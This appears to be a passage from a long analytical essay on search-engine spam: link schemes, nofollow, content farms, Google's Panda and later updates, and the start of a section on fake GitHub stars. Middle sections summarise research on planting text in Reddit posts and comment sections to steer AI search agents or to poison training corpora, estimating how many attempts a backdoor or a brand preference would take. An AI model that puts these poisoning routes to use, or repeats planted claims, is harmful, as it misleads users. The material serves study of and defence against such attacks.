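One well-documented case suggests that the speed of Google's penalties mattered more than their severity. SISTRIX's *The Game of Cat and Mouse* follows a German voucher site that relied on manipulated links from November 2011. Each time Google demoted the site, its owner moved it to a new domain, ten times in seven years. On SISTRIX's visibility score, the second domain peaked at more than three times the first's highest level, and the third at nearly four times the second's. Google took more than nine months to demote the third and fourth versions, possibly because the site was reasonably useful and had attracted honest links too. After the 2016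 change, demotions came much faster and the site never recovered. The owner seems to have given up in June 2018.

SISTRIX chose this site because it was the most resilient spam project the article's author had seen, so its lifespan is weak evidence about ordinary spam. But SISTRIX also noticed fewer spam sites in its weekly lists of the biggest winners and losers in search, and thought that some spammers had moved on to hacking established sites, whose authority they could use until someone noticed. Somebody had hacked the singer James Blunt's website shortly before the article appeared.

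Google had meanwhile begun to rely on machine learning, and Google (2022) dates its AI-based spam filter, SpamBrain, to 2018. In December 2022 the company applied it to links for the first time. According to Google (2022), SpamBrain could now recognise both the sites that bought links and the sites that existed to pass them on, and Google would cancel any credit those links carried. Search Engine Roundtable (2022) noted that Google would not notify the affected site owners.

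Google's figures for these later defences sound impressive:

| Year | Google's own figure |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Spam links fell by almost half; less than 1% of results that users visited were spam |
| 2018 | Well under 1% of results that users visited were spam |
| 2019 | Its systems caught more than 90% of link spam; more than 99% of visits were free of spam |
| 2022 | It detected 50 times as many link spam sites as in its previous link spam update; more than 99% of visits were free of spam |

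Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report* (2018) gives the 2017 figures but says it is unclear how Google measured the fall in spam links. Google's *This year in Search Spam* (2019) covers 2018, Google (2020) covers 2019 and Google (2023) covers 2022. To know that it caught 90% of link spam, Google would need a good estimate of the spam it missed, and it didn't explain how it got one. The share of visits free of spam has a similar weakness, because a page that fools Google's systems counts as clean unless somebody checks it separately.

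That share also hardly changed in five years, while the number of link spam sites that Google detected rose greatly. Google may have needed to detect more sites to keep up with a growing volume of spam, or most of the additional sites may have been ones that few people would have visited anyway. Google seems to have contained link spam without getting rid of it.

### Who gains from a trust score

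Any score that starts from known good sites favours sites that are already well known. *Link Analysis* describes a shortcut in which a search engine takes its trusted pages from domains that restrict who can join, such as .edu and .gov, and says search engines were probably doing this routinely. Those domains are almost exclusively American, so it recommends that the trusted pages include equivalents from other countries. Gyöngyi's review had a similar gap, because he could not assess 43 of the 1,000 sampled sites, mainly East Asian ones that he could not read in English.

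Some of Cutts's readers said they saw this bias in their own results. One thought the 2013 update had let "the big fish" keep their places for good. Another had probably lost half their traffic after Penguin, mostly to Wikipedia and very old sites, but still believed Google was doing the right thing. A large, established site can offer searchers better pages as well as more links, so a shift in its favour isn't necessarily an error. But a new site with equally good pages can't build a history both quickly and honestly, and buying links is the obvious shortcut.

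Paid links are also harder to detect than link farms. A single link sold by a site with real readers looks the same to a search engine as a sincere recommendation. Sellers can be identified mainly when they link to many unrelated customers. SpamBrain, which can detect sites that exist to pass on links, is therefore probably better at catching specialist sellers than otherwise honest sites that occasionally sell a link.

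Google said in its report for 2019 that it had made paid links less effective, but its figures for 2022 appear to be the last detailed ones it has published on link spam, so it is hard to say how well paid links work in 2025 and 2026. Sellers were still advertising them openly in 2025, and there is no obvious reason they would have stopped. Continued sales show that customers expect the links to work, but this is weak evidence that they do, because buyers have trouble checking. In 2013 one of Cutts's readers asked whether the 120 links they had bought the week before had been a waste of money. A buyer today would find it harder to tell, because Google can cancel a link's value without notifying anyone, and a page that fails to rise may have stronger competitors.

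## Comment spam and planted posts on pages anyone can write to

Instead of paying for links, spammers could post them in comments on other people's blogs. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) gives "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site" as a typical example. Few readers would follow such a link, but a search engine might still count it when ranking the linked site.

### The nofollow label

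In January 2005 Google announced nofollow, a label that sites could add to a link's code. Google would give the linked page no ranking credit for a labelled link. Yahoo and MSN Search also adopted the label, and eWeek listed Blogger, WordPress, TypePad and the photo-sharing site Flickr among nofollow's supporters. Blog software could add it automatically to every link that an untrusted visitor posted, so bloggers didn't have to decide which links were spam.

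The programmer Simon Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, thought the label could help reduce comment spam if the big blog companies backed it. He also passed on a prediction by Mark Pilgrim, another blogger, that spammers would carry on anyway in the hope of hitting an undefended site.

Pilgrim seems to have been right. Castillo and Davison report that in April 2010 two companies that filtered comments, Akismet and Mollom, classed 83% and 90% of what they processed as spam. Sites that use a filter may attract more spam than most, and there is no matching figure from before 2005, so the nofollow label could have slowed the growth of spam. Castillo and Davison knew of no public study of whether it deterred spammers or improved rankings. In January 2019 Google closed comments on its webmaster blog, where it had explained much of its spam policy, because most were off-topic or spam, according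 to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*.

The likely reason is that software made posting comments almost free. Suppose a comment costs a hundredth of a cent to post and an unlabelled link is worth ten cents. Spam is then profitable as long as more than one blog in a thousand leaves its links unlabelled. Nofollow could therefore protect Google's rankings while doing little for bloggers, who still had to remove the spam.

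Filters helped bloggers more. In one test that Castillo and Davison describe, Thomason ran an e-mail spam filter on more than 6,000 comments, 78% of them spam. It missed less than 0.5% of the spam and wrongly blocked about 1% of the honest comments. Another method compared a comment's vocabulary with the page's, since most spam was unrelated to the page, but neither method checks whether a comment is true.

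The nofollow label also applied to honest links, so if a reader recommended a good page in a comment, that page got no credit. By 2009 about 2.7% of all links had the label, but almost three quarters of those pointed to another page on the same site, because owners were using nofollow to steer credit among their own pages. Labelled links to other people's sites made up only about 0.7% of all links.

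Google (2019) acknowledged that completely ignoring links labelled nofollow had deprived its search engine of their anchor text and of evidence that could help it recognise unnatural linking. From then on it treated nofollow as a hint, though it said it would generally still leave such links out of its rankings. It also introduced separate labels for sponsored links and for links in user-generated content. Google didn't say how useful the lost information would have been.

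### Planted posts in AI search answers

AI search tools find relevant web pages and pass their text to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. A comment no longer needs a link to be useful to a spammer, because its words can end up in the answer. Nofollow doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to links.

Reddit is an obvious target for planted posts. Anyone can post on it, volunteer moderators run its thousands of forums (called subreddits), and AI companies value it as a source of first-hand opinion. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google's parent company have signed content deals with the site. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* described an early failure in which Google's AI search suggested adding glue to a sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old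 Reddit post written as a joke, not as an attempt to fool a machine.

By 2026 companies were planting posts on purpose. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported accusations from the moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. They said that firms selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been secretly promoting their products there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects, partly for this reason and partly because of a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts. Peptides had been one of the most popular topics, so the ban was a substantial loss for honest members too. The moderators could see suspicious posts but couldn't tell how often chatbots repeated them.

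Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, estimated how often planted text would reach deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a report with citations, and change what they recommend. To avoid putting anything false online, they altered search results just before three open-source agents received them. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software. When they added about 13 words to a single page's entry, the text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and the planted recommendation appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time. They couldn't run the same test on the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, because those agents' searches happen on the companies'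 own servers.

Pranksters' posts have contributed to a false answer from a real product. On the subreddit r/poisonai, which started in January 2026 and has about 45,000 members, people post absurd claims hoping that AI systems will repeat them. A favourite is that Vice President JD Vance has died of rabies, and members reply to such posts as if they were true. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributed the error partly to the subreddit and partly to the AI combining its sources badly.

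The joke seems to have reached DuckDuckGo indirectly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The screenshot that Futurism published shows the question "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes the death and would match very few honest pages. The bloggers behind "miserable failure" also benefited from choosing a phrase with almost no competition. DuckDuckGo said somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it fixed the result. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* confirmed that the false answer no longer appeared.

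Chatbots that repeat planted claims have nearly always found them through search, though people often describe such episodes as poisoned training data. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes a reporter who published a made-up article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating it in less than 24 hours, though Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Developers don't retrain and release a model in a day, so the chatbots must have found the article by searching. DuckDuckGo says its Search Assist also generates answers from pages it finds on the web and cites one or two of them.

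Live retrieval of this kind doesn't change the model, so if the false page disappears or the search engine drops it, the next answer can't draw on it. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech point out that a planted text works only while its page stays indexed and ranks well, though they didn't measure how long that usually lasts. Copies can keep a claim going longer. For example, deleting every rabies post on Reddit would have left the WKNA49 article online. By contrast, a model trained on a false claim can keep repeating it after the source is gone.

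### Reddit's defences and what they miss

Reddit told AdNews (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026) that it bans accounts, relies on moderators, and increasingly uses language models to spot coordinated fake behaviour. It said its recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day, had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and had cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. If that last figure is right, users still see 80% as much spam as before. The figures cover all spam, so we can learn little from them about posts written for chatbots.

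Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, a Russian article on the Cornell research, adds that Reddit may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a human is behind them. This check should slow down a company with a thousand bots, but the members of r/poisonai could presumably all pass it. Reddit has taken no action against them anyway, because it considers the subreddit "clearly satire". Anyone who reads a few of its posts can see that, but a search tool that picks up a single post, or a copy on another site, may not recognize the satire.

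The companies that run AI search could also ignore pages that anyone can write to. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with one agent, it consulted 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5. The average score a model gave its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubted that the score reflected the loss of first-hand experience. They also tested filters for unnatural text, but the planted text was more fluent than the real comments, so removing the least fluent text would have dropped honest people's posts and kept the planted ones.

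### How many comments would reach a training corpus

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how much text planted in ordinary comment sections would reach training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that a page can take a comment, that the comment remains after software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the filters. They estimated each from real pages in Common Crawl but posted nothing on live sites.

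For the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages and found comment systems on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time. For the third, they ran the pages through filters from Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Basic rules on matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, or 5.5% overall. The inclusion rate is therefore

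$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%.

Roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor in UK AISI's experiments. To get that many into the corpus, somebody would have to try about 250 / 0.0013, or 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. Only about 6,300 comments would appear online, and one in 25 of them would reach the corpus. Spammers with automated tools have long worked on a larger scale than that.

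The filters removed most of the planted comments, but rarely because they recognised poison. They judge whole pages, so a comment is generally kept or removed along with the article above it. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages passed with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a difference they did not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. An attacker therefore seems to gain little from careful wording.

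The 0.13% figure is probably too high for a real campaign. Graf and colleagues counted every page with a comment system, but in their breakdown by platform, only 23% of those pages accepted comments from people without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the inclusion rate to about 0.03% and raises the number of attempts to more than 800,000. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters like Akismet. But the old filters checked for links and off-topic vocabulary, so a relevant comment with no link might get past them.

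Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia has of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents). The comparison overstates the danger, because somebody would have to comment on every page that allows comments to reach 0.13%.

Adverts also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but they were useless as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. A page normally loads its adverts by running a script after it opens, and Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. Most slots filled up, but about three quarters of the adverts sat in sealed frames that the crawler couldn't read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, and none of it came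 from advertisers.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to four kinds of poison, using about 250 to 310 pages for each:

| Kind of poison | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Garbled answers after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
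| Claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Having a model rewrite the training data works well against backdoors because the model tends to remove odd triggers, but it is a poor defence against planted preferences because a faithful rewrite keeps the planted claim.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare snapshots of a page to find text that visitors added later. These measures would target planted comments much more directly than current filters do, but they would also penalise honest commenters, as nofollow did.

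These figures all concern web text, so the 0.13% estimate can't be applied to a code corpus. A volunteer who wants to publish bad code can open a repository, so the 3.4% has no equivalent for code, and the filters for code are also different.

### What the planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text to test its effect. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers in favour of the first company in each pair. They mixed 40 of these into the training data and kept 20 for testing. The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text scored between 52% and 55%, close to the 50% that would show no preference.

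The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and planted text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. After pretraining, the researchers gave each model instruction tuning, a stage of post-training on example conversations, with no planted text in it. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to a model's score:

| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before tuning | After tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | After tuning |
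|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even the smallest share of planted text had a clear effect on the larger models. The amount of planted text may matter more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 0.01% share was 260,000 planted tokens for the smallest model, and its score rose by 9.5 points. For the 709-million-parameter model, a share ten times smaller, 0.001%, was about 284,000 tokens, and its score rose by 11.1 points.

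A campaign would need far more attempts if what matters is the planted tokens' share of the corpus rather than their number. If the number matters, 284,000 tokens is about 5,700 comments at roughly 50 tokens each, and at an inclusion rate of 0.13% somebody would have to try about 4 million pages to get them into a corpus. If the share matters, 0.001% of a corpus of 5 trillion tokens is a million comments, which would take more than 700 million attempts. Both totals are far above the 190,000 attempts for a backdoor. Graf and colleagues didn't test smaller amounts, so less might be enough.

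Instruction tuning then removed most of the preference, and it removed more from larger models. With 0.1% planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text was ordinary prose, without markers to show who was asking and who was answering, the effect on the largest model disappeared. The two or three points that remained in other cases could be chance, because there were so few test questions.

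This is encouraging for developers, but the largest model tested is tiny by 2026 standards, and Graf and colleagues tried only one tuning recipe. They also measured probabilities for prepared answers. A preference too weak to show up in that test might still influence a model's answer to an open question, such as which car to buy.

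## Content farms, from Google's Panda update to mass-produced AI text

By about 2008, a publisher could fill Google's results by paying people to write, without planting links or hiding text. Companies that critics called content farms hired freelancers to produce huge numbers of short, cheap articles matching what people searched for. Most of these articles were original and on topic, so a search engine evaluating any one of them would find little sign of manipulation. But hardly any would have existed without search engines, which makes them spam by the test Perkins proposed in 2001.

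### What an article cost and what it earned

Demand Media, which started in 2006, was the best-known content farm, and software chose its subjects. According to WNYC Studios, the software matched the most popular search terms with keywords that advertisers were paying to appear beside. Daniel Roth wrote in a 2009 Wired profile of the company that it also checked how much competition a topic already had. The software drew on nearly a terabyte of search data, traffic patterns and keyword prices, according to a passage from Roth's profile quoted in *In Search of the Lost Paycheck* (Ross, 2016). Demand was looking for topics with little competition, like those that had made Google bombs easy, but only if advertisers would pay to appear beside them.

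Title proofers then checked the suggested titles, according to MediaShift (2010), and freelancers did the writing. Poynter reported that the freelancers earned $15 an article and $20 a video. Copy editors got $3.50 an article, as one recalled in The Awl's *My Summer on the Content Farm*. The fees for an edited article came to about $18.50, and Nieman Lab noted that Demand assigned a piece only when it expected to earn enough from it. If each visit brought in one cent of advertising, for example, the article would need 1,850 visits to cover those fees. It could collect them over several years, because advice on planning a wedding shower goes out of date slowly.

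In the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), one contributor compared the work to a job at McDonald's but also found it "weirdly addictive". Other farms paid far less. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim remembered farms that gave students 50 cents an article and had them write thousands on each topic. His recollections appear in the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the government's antitrust case against Google.

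Poynter put Demand's output at about 4,000 articles and videos a day from more than 10,000 freelancers. It expected the company to take in $200 million that year and pay $17 million of it to contributors. Fortune (2011) reported revenue of $253 million for 2010 and quoted an analyst who said Demand wrote 2 million articles in a year. That seems a little high, since Poynter's figure of 4,000 a day comes to about 1.5 million a year. WNYC Studios reported that investors valued the company at more than $1.5 billion when it went public in early 2011.

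### How Google built Panda

Google had accidentally made the problem worse. Search Engine Land's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update* summarises a Wired interview in which two Google engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, said that a new indexing system had helped make shallow content more visible. They said Google responded by asking outside testers questions about sample sites, such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card, and then looking for measurable features that would reproduce the testers' answers.

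Google published 23 questions of this kind in *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011). One was whether a site chose topics based on its readers' real interests or by guessing what would rank well. Another was whether many outside writers had mass-produced the content. Together they describe Demand Media almost exactly, but a computer can't answer them directly. Google didn't disclose the signals it used instead.

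Kim's account of how Google builds most of its ranking signals gives a fair idea of the method. Engineers gather data about pages, such as their content, users' clicks and labels from human raters. They fit a curve to the data by regression and choose a threshold. A typical curve is the sigmoid:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

Each $x$ is something a computer can measure, such as the share of a site's text that also appears elsewhere. $P$ is the predicted chance that a rater would call the site poor, and the regression finds the $b$ and weights $w$ that best fit the raters' judgments. A site whose $P$ is above the threshold drops in the rankings. Panda may have been more complicated than this. Tu and colleagues train their code classifiers in much the same way, except that a language model provides the ratings.

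Google warned that under Panda, poor pages on one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest, and advised owners to improve, merge or remove them, or move them to another domain. Penalizing whole sites made sense against content farms, because one shallow article could be an honest writer's hurried work, but 100,000 of them show a pattern. However, it also hurt good pages on poor sites. Suppose a search engine ranks each page by the average of its own quality and its site's. An article rated 0.9 on a site that averages 0.3 scores 0.6, and ranks below an article rated 0.7 on a site that also averages 0.7.

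Google announced Panda in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* on 24 February 2011. The update noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries, almost four times the share of English queries that Penguin changed a year later. In April, Google extended Panda to English searches worldwide. Google (2011) said it had also begun using data on which sites people blocked, and that the new signals affected about 2% of US queries. When Panda reached other languages in August, it changed 6% to 9% of queries in most of them, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

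Google supported its claim that Panda was accurate with data from a browser extension, launched the week before, that let people block sites from their search results. Panda had not used this data, yet it dealt with 84% of the several dozen domains that people blocked most. This is decent evidence that Panda caught sites that users disliked, though the extension's early users may not have been typical. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many sites that users liked were also demoted.

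### Who lost traffic

Panda hurt Demand Media, but probably less than its critics had hoped. Adweek's *Google Behind Sudden Demand Media Pay Boost*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the February and April changes cut visits from search engines to eHow, Demand's largest site, by roughly 20%, and its total page views by 12%. Panda had made very cheap articles less profitable, so Demand tried to recover by paying for better ones. It offered some writers up to $350 for a feature, more than 20 times the old rate. Fortune called the update the company's "moment of reckoning". Demand later changed its name to Leaf Group.

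Smaller publishers were less able to adapt. Search Engine Watch's *Google* (2011) reported that many of the sites that lost traffic had laid off staff and that others had no doubt closed. Some of these sites surely deserved their demotion. Google also said that it had made more than a dozen other changes since launching Panda, and that some site owners had mistaken the effects of those changes for Panda's.

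Panda's clearest injustice was to sites whose text had been copied. It demoted sites full of material that appeared elsewhere, so Google had to work out who had published the material first. According to Plagiarism Today's *How Web Spam is Evolving* (2014), Google got this wrong "with some regularity", and the original site then fell further in the rankings than the copy. New sites with little established trust were the most exposed. Code curators face the same problem when they remove near-duplicates. If they keep the version with the most stars, a popular copy can displace a little-known original, although the original's author loses only a place in a training set.

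Google gave owners no timetable for recovery. Its guidance said only that removing or improving weak pages "could eventually help" the good ones.

### The same business with cheaper text

Language models then made writing almost free, which greatly weakened the effect of a demotion. Suppose each visit earns one cent, and a machine-written article costs two cents instead of $18.50. It pays for itself after two visits. For a human-written article with 2,000 expected visits, a 20% loss of traffic, like eHow's, would turn a $1.50 profit into a $2.50 loss. A machine-written article with the same traffic would still make almost $16. To make that publisher's business unprofitable, a search engine has to take away nearly all of its traffic or find the site within days.

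In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Google launched its first "helpful content" update, which targeted pages written more for search engines than for people. Like Panda, it acted on whole sites, according to Google documentation quoted by GSQi, the consultancy of search specialist Glenn Gabe.

The September 2023 version caused the most anger. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, complained the following February that well-known magazines were outranking it with recommendations for products they didn't seem to have tested. Owners who rewrote or deleted pages saw no benefit for a long time. In March 2024 Search Engine Roundtable covered a report that no site hit by the update had recovered, and on 1 April, more than six months after the update, it was still reporting no recoveries. Some of those sites may have deserved their lower rankings, but if even owners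 who made real improvements got nothing for them, the system was slow to correct its mistakes.

The best measurement of search results from this period is *Is Google Getting Worse?*, which Janek Bevendorff and colleagues published in January 2024. For a year, they repeatedly ran 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. For comparison, they ran the same searches through a plain retrieval system on a large snapshot of the web. Only a small share of the web's product reviews contained affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission on sales, but most of the search results did. According to a summary by *The Google Record*, a website critical of the company, higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimised for search, used more affiliate links and were of lower quality. Review spam repeatedly entered the results and dropped out again as search engines and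 spammers adjusted to each other.

This study shows that more than a decade after Panda, commercial publishers could still get a great deal of mediocre text into the top results of three search engines. People often cite it as proof that Google was deteriorating, but it covered a single year that ended in 2023, so it can't show whether results were better in 2015. It also looked at product reviews, which are among the most commercial searches.

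Nobody seems to have repeated those searches since, and some researchers have moved on to other kinds of manipulation. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network devoted to generative engine optimisation, the business of getting clients into AI-written search answers. Its findings can't be compared with those of Bevendorff and colleagues, because getting into a written answer differs from ranking in a list of links.

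Google added three rules to its spam policies in March 2024. The rule on scaled content abuse bans producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them, so Google no longer had to prove that a machine had written a page. The rule on expired domains covers people who buy a lapsed web address and fill it with poor content, hoping to benefit from the links its previous owner earned. The rule on site reputation abuse covers site owners who let others publish pages on their site to take advantage of its search ranking.

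Enforcement became more frequent. Google lists one spam update in 2025 and four in 2026, in March, June, August and September. They took from 19.5 hours to almost 27 days to roll out, but rollout time doesn't measure how much spam they removed. Not every update covered all kinds of spam, and the August 2025 update left out links and rented reputation, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025).

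Montti (2026) reported in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* that Google's August 2026 spam update seems to have hit mass-produced AI text particularly hard. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) describes several sites that dropped heavily, including one that had published AI-written and template-based pages on a subject where bad advice could do serious harm. A demoted site can also disappear from Google's AI answers, and from ChatGPT's when ChatGPT draws on Google. Gabe found that sites can recover if they stop spamming, but that recovery usually takes months. He learned of some of these cases because the companies asked him for help, so they are examples of what Google can catch and can't be used to estimate how much it misses.

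### Rented reputation and the European Commission

A new site full of cheap text has no reputation, but its owner can publish on an established site instead. For instance, a newspaper might let another company run a section of discount codes on its domain and share the income. The section ranks well because of the reputation the newspaper earned through its journalism. People in the trade call this parasite SEO, and Google prohibits it under its site reputation policy.

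At first the rule worked quickly. In January 2025 Google issued what were probably its first such penalties in Germany. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported that the top results of a search for discount codes, which had shown many news sites, no longer included third-party content. Publishers couldn't get around a penalty by moving the section elsewhere on the same domain. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving it might lead to wider action against the site.

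Many publishers thought Google was punishing a normal source of income. News companies routinely earn money from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and a penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026). The European Commission took up the complaint under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts the largest online platforms, and opened formal proceedings on 13 November 2025 (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*). The legal test was whether Google gave publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine (SCL, *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*, 2025).

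Google called the investigation misguided, but a breach could have led to a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported that by May 2026 Google had offered to change the policy. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million for two other breaches of the same law, including €460 million for favouring its own services in search, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

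Google gave way on 28 August, when it said in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from 30 August these penalties would not affect people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from its host site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. Site owners who dispute a decision can still ask Google to reconsider, and some can then go to mediation. The penalties still apply elsewhere, so the same page can now rank much higher in Berlin than in Boston.

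Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". He said the Commission would monitor whether the new arrangement complied with the law, but did not say the case was closed. Google still maintains that reading the law too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

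The European arrangement may be the better defence. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares separation to withdrawing a subsidy and notes that a discount section might rank the same either way. Google made a similar change to Penguin in 2016, when it began ignoring bad links instead of punishing the sites they led to. A code curator could also judge an unfamiliar folder in a popular project by its own content, without giving it credit for the project's stars. The drawback is that separation may be slow. Google says only that it happens "over time", and a spammer with very cheap text may need just a few days of traffic.

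Spammers can also exploit a site's reputation without renting space on it. They were already hacking trusted sites by 2014, according to Plagiarism Today. In *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2024) found ads for illegal goods and services appearing in search results under the names of tens of thousands of high-ranking websites. The advertisers didn't need the owners' permission or continuing control of the sites. All four search engines in the study were affected, especially Google and Bing.

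### What outlasted Demand Media

Kim told Google's lawyers in 2025 that the quality score was still "hugely important". It depends mostly on the site and hardly at all on the query. It is based partly on PageRank, which he described as a measure of distance from a known good source. That is much closer to TrustRank than to the formula that link farms exploited. Google still scores whole sites for quality as it did in 2011, but the filter has needed a team of engineers and regular repairs ever since. Kim also said that people complain most about page quality, and that AI is making it worse.

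Content farming has lasted better than the company that made it famous. Panda made $15 articles less profitable, but publishers still had good reason to try if they could find cheaper text or publish on a more reputable site. Volunteers who poison code training data have no profit to lose, so a filter can only keep their files out.

A score for a whole site or repository should work well against a crowd that publishes thousands of similar projects, because their similarity makes them detectable. It would be much less effective against someone who gets a single faulty file accepted into a respected project, because the file would benefit from the project's reputation, just as a discount section on a newspaper's site benefits from the newspaper's.

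## Fake GitHub stars and popularity as a filter for code

GitHub stars are the best-known measure of a code repository's standing. Any user can star a repository once, and GitHub displays the total prominently. People use stars to bookmark a project, recommend it to their followers or show support for whoever runs it. Owners can also star their own projects, so *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a study of altered software releases, treats two stars as the minimum evidence of popularity. Programmers look at stars when choosing between libraries, and investors look at them when evaluating startups, so people have good reasons to fake them.

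### Buying, swapping and rewarding stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to get insincere stars. Merchants sell them in batches, users join exchanges where they star each other's projects, and companies offer gifts to people who star theirs. GitHub prohibits all three. The buyers include startups hoping to impress investors, programmers padding their CVs, and criminals who want malware to look trustworthy.

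In July 2024 the sellers that He and colleagues found were charging between 10 cents and about $2 a star. Part of the difference in price comes from how long the stars last. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that stars costing €0.08 came from automated accounts, and that GitHub detected these accounts and removed them and their stars within a month. "Quality" stars, from accounts that were harder to recognise as fake, cost ten times as much.

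In January 2025 Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, expected stars to become more expensive as GitHub cracked down. The cheapest ones don't seem to have risen in price. The blog post *how to ruin all of package management* (2025) found 100 stars on sale for $8 that December, though it doesn't say how long the stars lasted.

### How StarScout finds fake stars

In a study presented at a leading software engineering conference in 2026, Hao He and colleagues wrote a program called StarScout to search a public archive of GitHub activity, which contains 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for two patterns.

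The low-activity signature is meant to identify throwaway accounts. An account matches if it has starred only one repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Somebody who signs up to star a friend's project and never comes back also matches, so StarScout ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them. The threshold is 50 because merchants often sell a minimum of 50 stars.

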